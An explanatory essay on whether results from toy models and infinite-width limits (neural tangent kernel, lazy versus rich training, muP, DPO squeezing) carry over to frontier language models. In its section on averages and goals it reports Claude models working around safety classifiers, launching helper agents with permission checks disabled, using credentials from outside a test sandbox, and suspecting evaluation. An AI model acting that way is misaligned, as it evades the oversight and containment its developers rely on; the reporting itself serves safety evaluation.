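# Whether results from toy models and idealized limits transfer to frontier language models

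## What do the theories simplify, and what would count as transfer?

Researchers in deep learning theory try to explain mathematically why neural networks learn what they learn. Their exact results come from simplified systems, such as networks without nonlinear parts, networks of infinite width, or small networks trained only on arithmetic. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are finite and nonlinear, and they learn from trillions of words. People who argue about AI safety still draw on the theory, for example when they claim that training favours simple solutions and infer from this what goals a future model will have. Such an inference depends on how well results from the simplified systems carry over to real models.

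Here, a *toy model* is a network, dataset or task that researchers have simplified so they can calculate its behaviour or inspect it completely. An *idealized limit* is the behaviour a system approaches as some quantity, such as the number of neurons in a layer, goes to infinity or zero. *Transfer* means that a result from such a setting also holds in a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

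### How a frontier model comes about

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers θ, called parameters or weights. The function consists of layers, each of which typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The numbers that the inner layers output for a given input are called the network's features.

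*Kimi K3* is the model card for a 2026 Moonshot AI model with 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. Like nearly all language models, Kimi K3 is a transformer. It receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 160,000) and represents each one as a list of 7,168 numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each position, and a second block processes each position separately. In nearly all layers, this second block is divided into 896 "experts". The model routes each token to 16 of them, so only 104 billion parameters are active for each token. The final layer produces a probability for every token that might come next.

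The loss measures how bad those probabilities are. For a text of n tokens it is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it; θ),

which is zero if the model gave probability 1 to every token that actually came. Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps, θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where ∇L is the direction of steepest increase and η is the learning rate. Large models use refinements of this rule. Adam gives each weight its own step size, based on its recent gradients. Muon reshapes the update to a whole weight matrix so that a few directions do not dominate it.

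Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous body of text. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on Kimi K3's predecessor, describes pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens. For the smaller model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the main stage covers 17.5 trillion tokens in batches of 33 million, or roughly 530,000 steps. Three shorter stages follow, with longer texts and smaller batches. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant.

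Post-training turns it into one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a grader or an automatic test scores them, and the update makes the better-scored ones more likely. Developers now chain several post-training steps. According to *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, an outside summary of the Kimi K3 report, Moonshot first trained the model on example answers, then used RL to make nine specialist versions, and finally trained a single model to match the specialists on text the single model had written. Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes pretraining on a mix of internet text, other datasets and synthetic data from other models, followed by post-training toward the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Its training section gives no parameter or token count.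 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), found no meaningful change in that section of the successor's card.

### Three ways to make training calculable

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) divides a learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. Researchers can record all four exactly, along with every weight at every training step. But the interactions among the four are too complicated to calculate, so theorists simplify one or more of them until the equations can be solved.

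**Linear models.** A deep linear network drops the nonlinear operations and keeps the layers: f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. The smallest case already shows why anyone bothers. Take one input and two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x, and suppose the correct answer is s·x. If both weights start at the same small value and the learning rate is tiny, their product a = w₁w₂ follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The solution is an S-shaped curve: a stays almost flat for a long time, then climbs quickly and levels off at s. Starting from a₀, it gets halfway after a time of about ln(s/a₀)/(2s), so the network learns a task component that is twice as strong in roughly half the time. In work that Simon and colleagues treat as canonical, Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that the training of a large deep linear network splits into many independent equations of this type, provided the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights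 suitably aligned. The network then learns its task one component at a time, strongest first. But because a product of matrices is itself a matrix, a deep linear network can only represent a linear function of its input, however many layers it has, and no linear function comes close to modelling language.

Linearization can also act on the weights. Here the theorist replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

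f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The linearized network is still a complicated function of x, but training it on squared error is ordinary linear regression with a fixed set of features. Theorists can then calculate its expected error on new data using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. But the features stay as they were at the start of training (the "lazy" regime), whereas real networks usually reshape them to suit the data (the "rich" regime). Simon and colleagues note that linearized networks often need far more examples than real ones do.

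Some theories simplify a network by taking a quantity to infinity or zero. With infinitely many neurons in each layer, a theorist can describe them by a distribution instead of tracking each one. With infinitely many layers, the features change continuously from input to output. As the learning rate approaches zero, the steps of gradient descent approach a smooth path described by a differential equation. These limits don't necessarily remove nonlinearity, and if the weights are scaled suitably, features can still change during training.

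Choosing which limit to take is harder than it looks. If the number of parameters goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the network can fit every example perfectly, and the theory no longer captures how loss depends on model size, which is the relationship developers care about most. If data and parameters grow together in a fixed ratio, the theory can still capture it. Kimi K3's width of 7,168 is much larger than one but tiny compared with trillions of tokens, so it is not obvious which limit the model is near. Architectures also change. The infinite-depth limits that Simon and colleagues review shrink what each layer adds to a running sum, but Kimi K3 and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* have replaced that plain sum with a learned weighting across layers.

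The third approach keeps a real nonlinear network but trains it on **small artificial tasks**. A network might learn addition modulo a fixed number (clock arithmetic), or a "student" network might learn to imitate a small "teacher" network whose weights the researcher knows. Features do change during training in these experiments, and researchers can sometimes read the learned algorithm directly from the weights. However, the experiments leave out natural data, and their results tend to be specific to the setup studied. Simon and colleagues judge that each such model captures a slice of nonlinear learning and that no framework unites them.

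### What is still missing

Even taken together, these settings leave out a good deal of what happens to a frontier model.

Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language model theory, that classical learning theory assumes independent samples from one unchanging source, while web text mixes many sources that differ in kind and quality. Experiments on small tasks usually repeat the same few thousand examples, so a network can memorize them long before it finds the general rule. Pretraining passes over most of its text about once, so nearly every batch is new. The gap between performance on training examples and new ones, the main subject of much classical theory, therefore matters much less.

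The optimizer differs too. Exact solutions mostly assume plain gradient descent with tiny steps, and Simon and colleagues consider it an open question why Adam and Muon do better on language models. Findings about optimizers do not reliably carry over even from one stage of training to the next. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites evidence that Muon reaches the same pretraining loss as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with about 52% of the computation. The evidence for post-training is mixed. One group reports minor gains, while others find that switching an Adam-pretrained model to Muon can do harm. If a result about full-scale models can fail to carry over from pretraining to post-training of the same model, there is at least as much reason to doubt that a result about a two-layer network will apply to them.

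Most solvable models also have one dataset and one loss, whereas a frontier model is trained on a series of datasets and losses. Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, which are far from the small random weights the theory assumes. In RL, the data also depends on the model, which an equation for learning from fixed data does not cover. Pretraining minimizes an average over a fixed set of texts, but RL maximizes the average score E[R(y)] over outputs y that the current model generates, so every update changes the distribution of the next batch. A similar dependence arises when developers merge specialist models by training the merged model on its own output, as *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes for twelve specialists.

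### Four grades of transfer

The theory can still be useful despite these simplifications. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas, where R is a constant. Physicists derive it for infinitely many particles that exert no forces on one another. No such gas exists, but the law is accurate for ordinary air. Simon and colleagues use this example to defend infinite limits in deep learning. The comparison is fair, and it also helps separate the possible meanings of "transfer".

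- **A number carries over.** For air in a room, the formula gives the pressure to well within one percent. In deep learning, the corresponding case is a quantity calculated or tuned in the simple setting that remains correct in the large model without refitting. Some rules for setting the learning rate come close to this.
- **A direction of effect carries over.** In a strongly compressed gas the formula gives the wrong pressure, but heating the gas in a closed container still raises it. A network example comes from an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues reproduced with a 200-neuron student and a three-neuron teacher. With the student's output scaled by 0.1, its weights moved and gathered around the teacher's directions; scaled by 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell. A larger multiplier means less feature change, as the limit predicts, even in a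 network this small.
- **A mechanism carries over.** Pressure comes from molecules striking the walls, in the dense gas as in the ideal one. For a network, the claim would be that the same internal process produces the same effect in the toy model and the frontier model. Matching behaviour is weak evidence for that, since different processes can give the same output. Someone has to intervene on the large model's internals and see whether the behaviour changes as it should.
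- **The result only suggests what to look for.** Squeeze a vapour that has begun to condense, at constant temperature, and the pressure does not rise at all. There the law fails even on direction, though it still tells a physicist which quantities to measure. Simon and colleagues claim mainly this much for solvable models, which they value for revealing phenomena "to look for" in realistic systems.

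These grades of transfer are not strictly ordered, because a mechanism can transfer even when every number changes. The grade needed depends on the use, since a forecast requires a number but a choice between two training methods may require only the direction of an effect. A formula with constants fitted to large models is not transfer in any of these senses, however well it forecasts, because the prediction did not come from a simplified setting.

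Physicists know how large the gas law's error is, but the equivalent error in deep learning is unknown. In a gas, random fluctuations shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of particles. A litre of air holds some 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so its fluctuations are below one part in a hundred billion. If the same rule held for a neural network layer 7,168 wide, the fluctuations would be about one percent. Experiments have to determine whether the rule holds and whether one percent matters. Simon and colleagues use the name "Discretization Hypothesis" for the belief that real networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones, and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

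### Averages and goals

The best results in deep learning theory concern aggregates, above all the loss, whereas arguments about alignment concern a model's goals and how it will behave in new situations. Similarly, the gas law predicts pressure, which is an average over a huge number of collisions, but not where any one molecule will go.

Two models can have almost the same average loss and still behave very differently in rare situations. Suppose they differ only on one token in a million, where their losses are 5 units apart, which is a drastic difference in behaviour. Their average losses then differ by 0.000005, which is too small to see on a training curve. If a situation never came up in training, the training loss places no direct constraint on what either model does in it. Developers do worry about rare behaviour. Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions,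 Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, worked around safety classifiers or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled.

The frequency of bad behaviour is also an average, so in principle a theory could address it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A theory of such rates would need a mathematical definition of the behaviour, and none exists. Simon and colleagues observe that meaningful categories are hard to define mathematically even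 in simple cases, such as separating dogs from cats by pixel values, and they place their own theory farthest from the study of a model's personality and goals.

It would also need to specify which situations to average over, which is a problem even for direct measurement. Both 5.2 models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside the tests harder to predict.

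## Does the infinite-width limit describe real networks?

Theorists have worked out the infinite-width limit more fully than any other idealization of deep learning. In the first version of this limit, a network's features don't change during training, so it describes pretraining poorly. It describes some kinds of fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) much better, and theorists have since found infinite-width limits in which features do change.

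### From a Taylor expansion to kernel regression

The linearized network of the previous section keeps only the first two terms of a Taylor expansion around the starting weights θ₀. The first term it drops is ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(x)(θ − θ₀), where H(x) contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Dropping this and all later terms causes little error as long as ∇f hardly changes while the weights move.

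Suppose we train on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with the squared error ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and very small steps. The weights follow dθ/dt = −Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the output on any input x, seen or unseen, then follows

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The equation holds for any smooth network, but K depends on the current weights. In a real network, K therefore changes during training, so we can't predict from the equation alone where training will end.

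In the linearized network K keeps its starting value, and the equation has a solution. Let **K** be the matrix of K's values on pairs of training examples and r the list of training errors. Then dr/dt = −**K**r, and if **K** is invertible, training ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ**K**⁻¹(y − f₀),

where f₀ is the network's output before training and k(x) lists K(x, xᵢ) for each training example. Statisticians call this kernel regression. The network predicts by comparing a new input with every training example and adding up their contributions, weighted by similarity. It learns some patterns faster than others, since the part of the error along an eigenvector of **K** with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt).

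Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the neural tangent kernel K stays constant throughout training in the infinite-width limit. This happens because the change in the output is spread over so many neurons that each one barely moves. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x), where φ is the nonlinearity and the weights start at ordinary random values. Moving one neuron's weights by δ changes the output by only about δ/√N. But all N neurons can move in a helpful direction at once, so if each moves by about 1/√N, the output changes by about N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. As N grows, each neuron needs to move less, so the features also change less.

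Before training, the weights in this sum are independent and random. The output is therefore a sum of N independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as N grows. The outputs on any set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so in this limit the untrained network is a Gaussian process, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). For one hidden layer, the covariance between the outputs on x and x′ is the average of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′) over random w. For deeper networks, the calculation is repeated layer by layer.

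Conditioning the NNGP on training data describes what we would get by drawing networks at random and keeping only those that fit the data. Some arguments about scheming use this idea. Gradient descent generally gives a different answer, even at infinite width, because the NTK contains the NNGP covariance plus further terms from training the inner weights. Like the NTK limit, the NNGP limit with a fixed dataset has no feature learning (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025, *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*).

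### Lazy and rich training

Width is not the only thing that can freeze a network's features. A large output multiplier α does so too, as in the 200-neuron experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) in the previous section. A model with two weights is enough to see why:

f = α(ab − 1), starting at a = b = 1, with target output 1.

The output starts at zero, and a and b stay equal by symmetry. The output reaches the target when ab = 1 + 1/α. The kernel is K = α²(a² + b²), so we can track it too.

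| | α = 30 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight after training | 1.017 | 3.32 |
| Final kernel ÷ starting kernel | 1.03 | 11 |
| Each weight according to the linearized model | 1.017 | 6 |
| True output at those weights | 1.008 | 3.5 |

With α = 30, training is lazy. The weights move about 1.7%, the kernel hardly changes, and the linearized model is right to within one percent. With α = 0.1, training is rich. The weights more than triple, and the true output at the linearized model's weights is 3.5 instead of 1.

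The example is lazy, even though nothing in it is wide, because the output changes steeply with the weights compared with how far it has to move. A task that requires only a small change in output would have the same effect as a large α, which matters for fine-tuning.

The multiplier also explains how an infinitely wide network can learn features. Dividing the output by N instead of √N makes the multiplier shrink as the network widens, so the weights have to move further to compensate. According to Simon and colleagues, the function then starts at zero everywhere, but each gradient step still changes it noticeably. Researchers first worked this out for networks with one hidden layer and called it the "mean-field" limit. The maximal update parameterization (muP), which the next section discusses, extends it to deep networks.

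### What frozen features cost

Learning with frozen features takes a lot of data. Suppose the correct answer is a cubic function of the input along a single direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the inputs have no preferred direction. A kernel that also has no preferred direction treats all of the roughly 167 million cubic terms alike, so it needs on the order of that many examples. A network that learns features can first find the relevant direction and then fit a curve along it, often with far fewer examples.

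Lauditi and colleagues calculate how much features learned on one task help with another in a linear network with one hidden layer. They first train the network on plentiful data whose target depends on one direction. In the infinite-width limit, the feature kernel gains a spike along that direction, with strength χ = √(1 + γ²) − 1, where γ sets how rich the training is. Lazy training (γ near 0) produces no spike, while γ = 10 gives χ ≈ 9. They then freeze the features and train on a second task. If its target depends on the same direction and there are half as many examples as input dimensions, their formula gives a test error of 0.5 without the spike and about 0.016 with it. If the second target is perpendicular to the first, the spike doesn't help. Features learned from too little data can make performance on the second task worse.

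*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls the strict lazy limit a poor model of networks with more than one layer, because those networks learn representations and networks in the limit do not. The book keeps the limit as a starting point and adds corrections that shrink as width grows. Features change in the corrected theory, but only slightly. For a network whose features change a lot, the rich limit seems a better starting point than the lazy limit with corrections.

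### Fine-tuning can be close to linear

A pretrained model already has useful features, so freezing them should hurt performance less. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They used 16 or 64 examples per label, with five random draws of the examples. They also calculated the NTK at the pretrained weights and used it to solve each task by kernel regression.

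On 12 of the 14 tasks, the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. On film reviews with 16 examples per label, it scored 88.3%, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. But it failed by a wide margin on TREC, a test of classifying questions by type, where it scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3%. With 64 examples per label, the gap narrowed from 24 points to 15 on TREC but grew from 8 to 12 on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

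Fine-tuning may not behave like a kernel even when the kernel solves the task, so Malladi and colleagues also tested directly for lazy training. They required the linearized model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries to change by a relative distance of less than 2. Eight tasks passed consistently. The researchers chose these thresholds by hand, and they are generous, since an entry could double and still count as fixed. On one task, sorting news by topic, the kernel did well but fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy, apparently because the best learning rate was too large.

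A prompt that phrased the task as filling in a blank ("It was [great/terrible]") brought fine-tuning and the kernel within about 3 points of each other on tasks where they were up to 16 points apart without it. The paper's theorem suggests why. If wider pretrained models come ever closer to solving a task before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning becomes lazy in the infinite-width limit. The prompt turns the task into the kind the model was pretrained on (though TREC's prompt was only a colon), so the output needs to move only a little, as in the two-weight example with a large α.

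Developers can also enforce lazy training by adding a penalty that keeps the weights near their pretrained values. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, then uses properties of the NTK to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform.

### What the kernel explains about preference training

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), Ren and Sutherland use the NTK to follow single training steps. For a step on example u, the change in the model's log-probabilities on another example o is approximately

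Δ log π(o) = −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u).

G is the difference between the model's prediction and the training target. K determines how much that difference affects the model's prediction on the other example, and the effect is stronger if the model treats the two examples as similar. A accounts for probabilities having to sum to one. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. K doesn't have to be constant, so this is a weaker condition than lazy training.

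Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 training examples from each of two datasets of human and AI preferences. During training, they tracked the probabilities of several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. Training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) also made the model more likely to answer one question with the training answer to another. They suggest that this causes some hallucinations.

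Ren and Sutherland's best-known result concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred answer and the rejected one. Oddly, DPO often makes the preferred answer less likely too. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect.

Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and training pushes the last one down. A gradient step of size 1 on the raw scores lowers the fourth score by 0.99 and raises the other three in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.80, 0.15 and 0.04. After normalization, the probabilities are about 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%, so only the most likely token has gained. If the second token was the preferred one, it has lost almost half its probability even though training didn't push it down directly. Actual DPO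 also pushes the preferred answer up, but this push can be too weak to make up for the loss.

The effect is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is common when another model or a person wrote it. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, almost every answer they tracked became less likely during DPO. The exception was the sequence made of the model's own top choice at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

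They therefore tried a counterintuitive remedy, training on the rejected answers as well during SFT so that those answers would be less unlikely when DPO began. The resulting model was slightly worse before DPO, but after four passes of DPO its answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

Ren and Sutherland proved the squeezing effect for logistic regression, found that it acts in the same direction in language models, and used it to improve training. But the proof relies on how models turn scores into probabilities, not on infinite width. Simon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear. That conclusion seems too strong, because the work assumes something weaker than laziness. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the negative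 updates make errors grow fastest along directions in which the loss curves sharply, and reduces the squeezing effect with an optimizer that penalizes curvature.

### Tests on larger models and on RL

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested linear approximations of published models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They linearized each network around its weights before a training stage, evaluated the linearized version at the weights from after that stage, and compared its predictions with those of the real trained model. They measured the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

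The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.125 for four models trained with RL on mathematics or code, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two SFT models. In a separate test on a 3-billion-parameter model, the NTK itself changed little under RL and much more under SFT.

How much the model has to change probably matters more than whether the training is supervised or RL. Malladi and colleagues' models stayed near-linear under supervised training, but they were trained on a few dozen examples of tasks they could nearly do. One of the SFT models in the newer test learned to write another model's long chains of reasoning, which is a much bigger change.

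The RL figures also make the linear theory look somewhat better than it is. If RL leaves most token probabilities almost unchanged, even the starting model would be close to the trained one, so a small divergence is weak evidence for the theory.

The linear approximation began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on hard problems for 2,048 steps instead of 512. The model stopped solving some easy problems, but it also solved more of the problems that the starting model had never solved. So the linear theory fits best while RL sharpens abilities the model already has. A frontier model's RL run may leave the lazy regime if it is long enough to teach the model new abilities.

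A second kind of linearity is easy to confuse with laziness. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that during RL both weights and output log-probabilities change at a nearly steady rate. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the training steps, in 13 settings with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The typical R², the share of variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.7 in every RL setting and around 0.4 for SFT. (A random walk plotted against time averages about 0.44, so the SFT figure is no evidence of a trend.)

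In lazy training, a model's outputs are linear in its weights, but they need not change at a steady rate over time because the errors shrink exponentially. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the straight paths mainly to noisy rewards. An RL grader typically scores a whole answer, so individual tokens get credit or blame they don't deserve, and only the most frequent patterns remain after averaging. When the researchers added similar noise to SFT, the median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58. When they raised the RL learning rate tenfold, the median R² for RL stayed above 0.7, which counts against the explanation that the weights hadn't moved far enough for the paths to curve.

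The straight paths allow numerical forecasts. By alternating 20 real RL steps with 100 extrapolated ones, Wang and colleagues reached 38% on a mathematics competition after 180 real steps, while ordinary RL needed 1,100 to reach the same score. Extrapolating too far at once made the model worse. Because the forecasts start from measurements of the large model itself, they support a simple description of RL but don't show an infinite-width result transferring.

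### Is a finite network an approximation to an infinite one?

The Discretization Hypothesis from the previous section is easiest to picture for width. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) writes a layer's output as an average over m neurons, replaces the average with an integral over a distribution of neurons, and recovers a finite layer by sampling from that distribution. A wider layer is then a better estimate of the same integral, much as a finer grid gives a better numerical solution of a differential equation.

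The hypothesis extends this picture to depth, learning rate and other finite settings. In Simon and colleagues' version, finite size typically makes a network perform worse, and its advantage is that it saves data, memory and computation. They say the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

Finite networks learn features and often outperform their own lazy (NTK) limit, which might seem to refute the hypothesis that infinite-width limits describe real networks. Theorists reply that the comparison should be with the rich limit, which keeps feature learning. That is a fair reply, but the hypothesis becomes hard to refute if every failure can be blamed on the choice of limit. One safeguard is to decide in advance how to choose the limit. *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (2020) splits the change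 in a network's output during training into several terms and proposes choosing limits in which fewer of them vanish. By this criterion, the NTK limit improves as learning rates get smaller, because the term it drops is then negligible in the finite network too.

Theorists haven't settled on how much to shrink what each layer adds to the running sum as a network gets deeper. Dividing each contribution by the depth makes the sum change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by the square root of the depth makes it follow a random walk. Simon and colleagues report that transformers approaching these two limits learn qualitatively different solutions, and that it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

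The order in which quantities go to infinity can also change the answer. Suppose we fit P random labels by least squares, using N random features. On average, the fit accounts for a share min(1, N/P) of the variation in the labels. If N goes to infinity first, the share is 1, because the model can fit every label. If P goes to infinity first, the share is 0. If they grow together with N = P/2, the share stays at one half. No one of these limits is correct in general, and which one is useful depends on N/P in the system we want to describe.

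Malladi and colleagues' fine-tuning runs used a few dozen to a few hundred examples and 125 million parameters, so a limit with fixed data and infinite width is a natural choice there. Pretraining uses far more data per parameter. AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base, for example, saw about 220 tokens per parameter in its main stage. Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computation also increase data roughly in proportion to parameters, so Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of this case will need a joint limit, in which data and width grow together. The choice of limit can also affect feature learning. In the Bayesian networks that Lauditi and colleagues review, the scaling that freezes the kernel for a fixed dataset no longer freezes it in the joint limit.

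## Do theories of learning rate and sharpness hold at large scale?

The main practical success that theorists claim for the infinite-width limit is a method for setting the learning rate. If the learning rate is too low, training wastes computation, and if it is too high, training diverges. Developers normally try several values, but they can't afford to do this with a frontier model. The maximal update parameterization (muP) is a set of rules that lets them tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. The rules often work, but the theory's explanation of why they work doesn't seem to hold for most of training.

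### Why a wider network takes bigger steps

A linear network with one hidden layer of n neurons computes f(x) = (v₁u₁ + ⋯ + vₙuₙ)x. In the standard setup, the weights start at random values, with each input weight uᵢ of size about 1 and each output weight vᵢ of size about 1/√n. The products vᵢuᵢ have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output starts with a size of about 1 whatever the width.

Now train on the input x = 1, and call the error r. One step of gradient descent adds ηr·uᵢ to each vᵢ and ηr·vᵢ to each uᵢ. The output therefore changes by about

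Δf ≈ ηr(Σuᵢ² + Σvᵢ²) ≈ ηr(n + 1).

Squares are never negative, so these terms add up instead of cancelling, and the change in output grows with the width n. With η = 0.002, a network of width 256 corrects about half its error in one step. At width 4,096, the output moves by eight times the error and training diverges.

Dividing the learning rate by 16 would stop the divergence, but it would also slow the input weights, which weren't moving too fast. The wide network would then learn almost entirely through its output weights, and its features would barely change (the lazy regime). muP adjusts each layer separately. When width increases sixteenfold, it divides the output weights' learning rate by 16, multiplies the input weights' learning rate by 16, and divides the output weights' starting variance by an extra factor of 16.

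| Share of the error corrected in one step | Through output weights | Through input weights |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 0.512 | 0.002 |
| Width 4,096, same learning rate | 8.192 | 0.002 |
| Width 4,096, learning rate ÷ 16 | 0.512 | 0.0001 |
| Width 4,096, muP | 0.512 | 0.002 |

The rules for Adam differ because Adam moves every weight by about η, however large its gradient is. A neuron inside the network sums n inputs, so n small moves in a helpful direction change its value by about ηn. muP therefore divides the learning rate of the inner weight matrices by 16 when width grows from 256 to 4,096. It doesn't change the rate for the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers.

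### The 2022 test and what followed

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested the recipe on language models in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model of width 256 with 40 million parameters, then copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with width 4,096 and 6.7 billion parameters. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

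The comparison had two flaws. The rerun used a different kind of attention by mistake, and numerical problems forced the researchers to train the muP model at higher precision than the baseline. They also couldn't check whether another learning rate would have done even better, because that would have required tuning the large model itself. Their evidence from small models is cleaner. On a translation task, they compared tuning a quarter-width model with tuning the full model directly, running each search 25 times with the same computing budget. The median score was 35.33 for the quarter-width method and 35.00 for direct tuning. When they copied settings from the small model without muP, training diverged.

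Several developers have since adopted the method. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the models whose published recipes use some variant of it. Its evidence for the largest commercial developers is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the 2022 paper, which OpenAI staff co-wrote. None of this establishes what developers do for the frontier models of late 2026.

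**Depth** needs its own rule. Theorists multiply what each of a transformer's L layers adds to the running sum by a factor c, which is either 1/√L or 1/L. If training shifts every layer's contribution by δ in a helpful direction, the sum shifts by Lcδ. To shift the sum by 1 when c = 1/√L, each layer needs to change by only 1/√L, which is an eighth in a 64-layer model and shrinks towards zero as depth grows, so the layers become lazy. When c = 1/L, each layer has to change by 1 at any depth. CompleteP, which Dey and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses 1/L so that every layer keeps learning features. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same depth rule from a condition on how much each weight matrix can stretch its input, rather than from laziness. It also extends muP to grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design common in current models. Both derivations are for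 particular architectures, and a model without a plain running sum, such as Kimi K3, may need a new one.

muP also has a version for mixture-of-experts models, such as Kimi K3. The version in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) divides the learning rate of the expert weights by width but keeps the base rate for the router that assigns tokens to experts. The best learning rate then transferred across widths but not across training lengths, since longer runs did better with a lower peak rate. This is a serious practical limit because test runs are usually short as well as small.

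A training setup can also keep the best learning rate stable across model sizes but produce worse models. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) covers models of 10 to 500 million parameters that predict users' actions instead of text. With muP, the best learning rate varied by a factor of only 2 across sizes, compared with 5 under the default setup, but the default setup had the lower loss at every size.

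### What makes the learning rate transfer?

The calculation for the linear network covered a single step from random weights. muP assumes that, as training continues, updates keep affecting a layer's output in the same way. Kosson and colleagues tested this assumption in LLaMA-style language models and found that it holds only briefly.

They split the effect of an update into two factors:

relative change in a layer's output = alignment ratio × relative change in its weights.

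The alignment ratio is how well the weight update lines up with the layer's inputs, divided by how well the existing weights do. At the start of training, it is proportional to the square root of the width, so a network 16 times wider needs relative weight changes 4 times smaller. In the experiments, however, the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width, and from then on wide and narrow networks needed relative changes of the same size.

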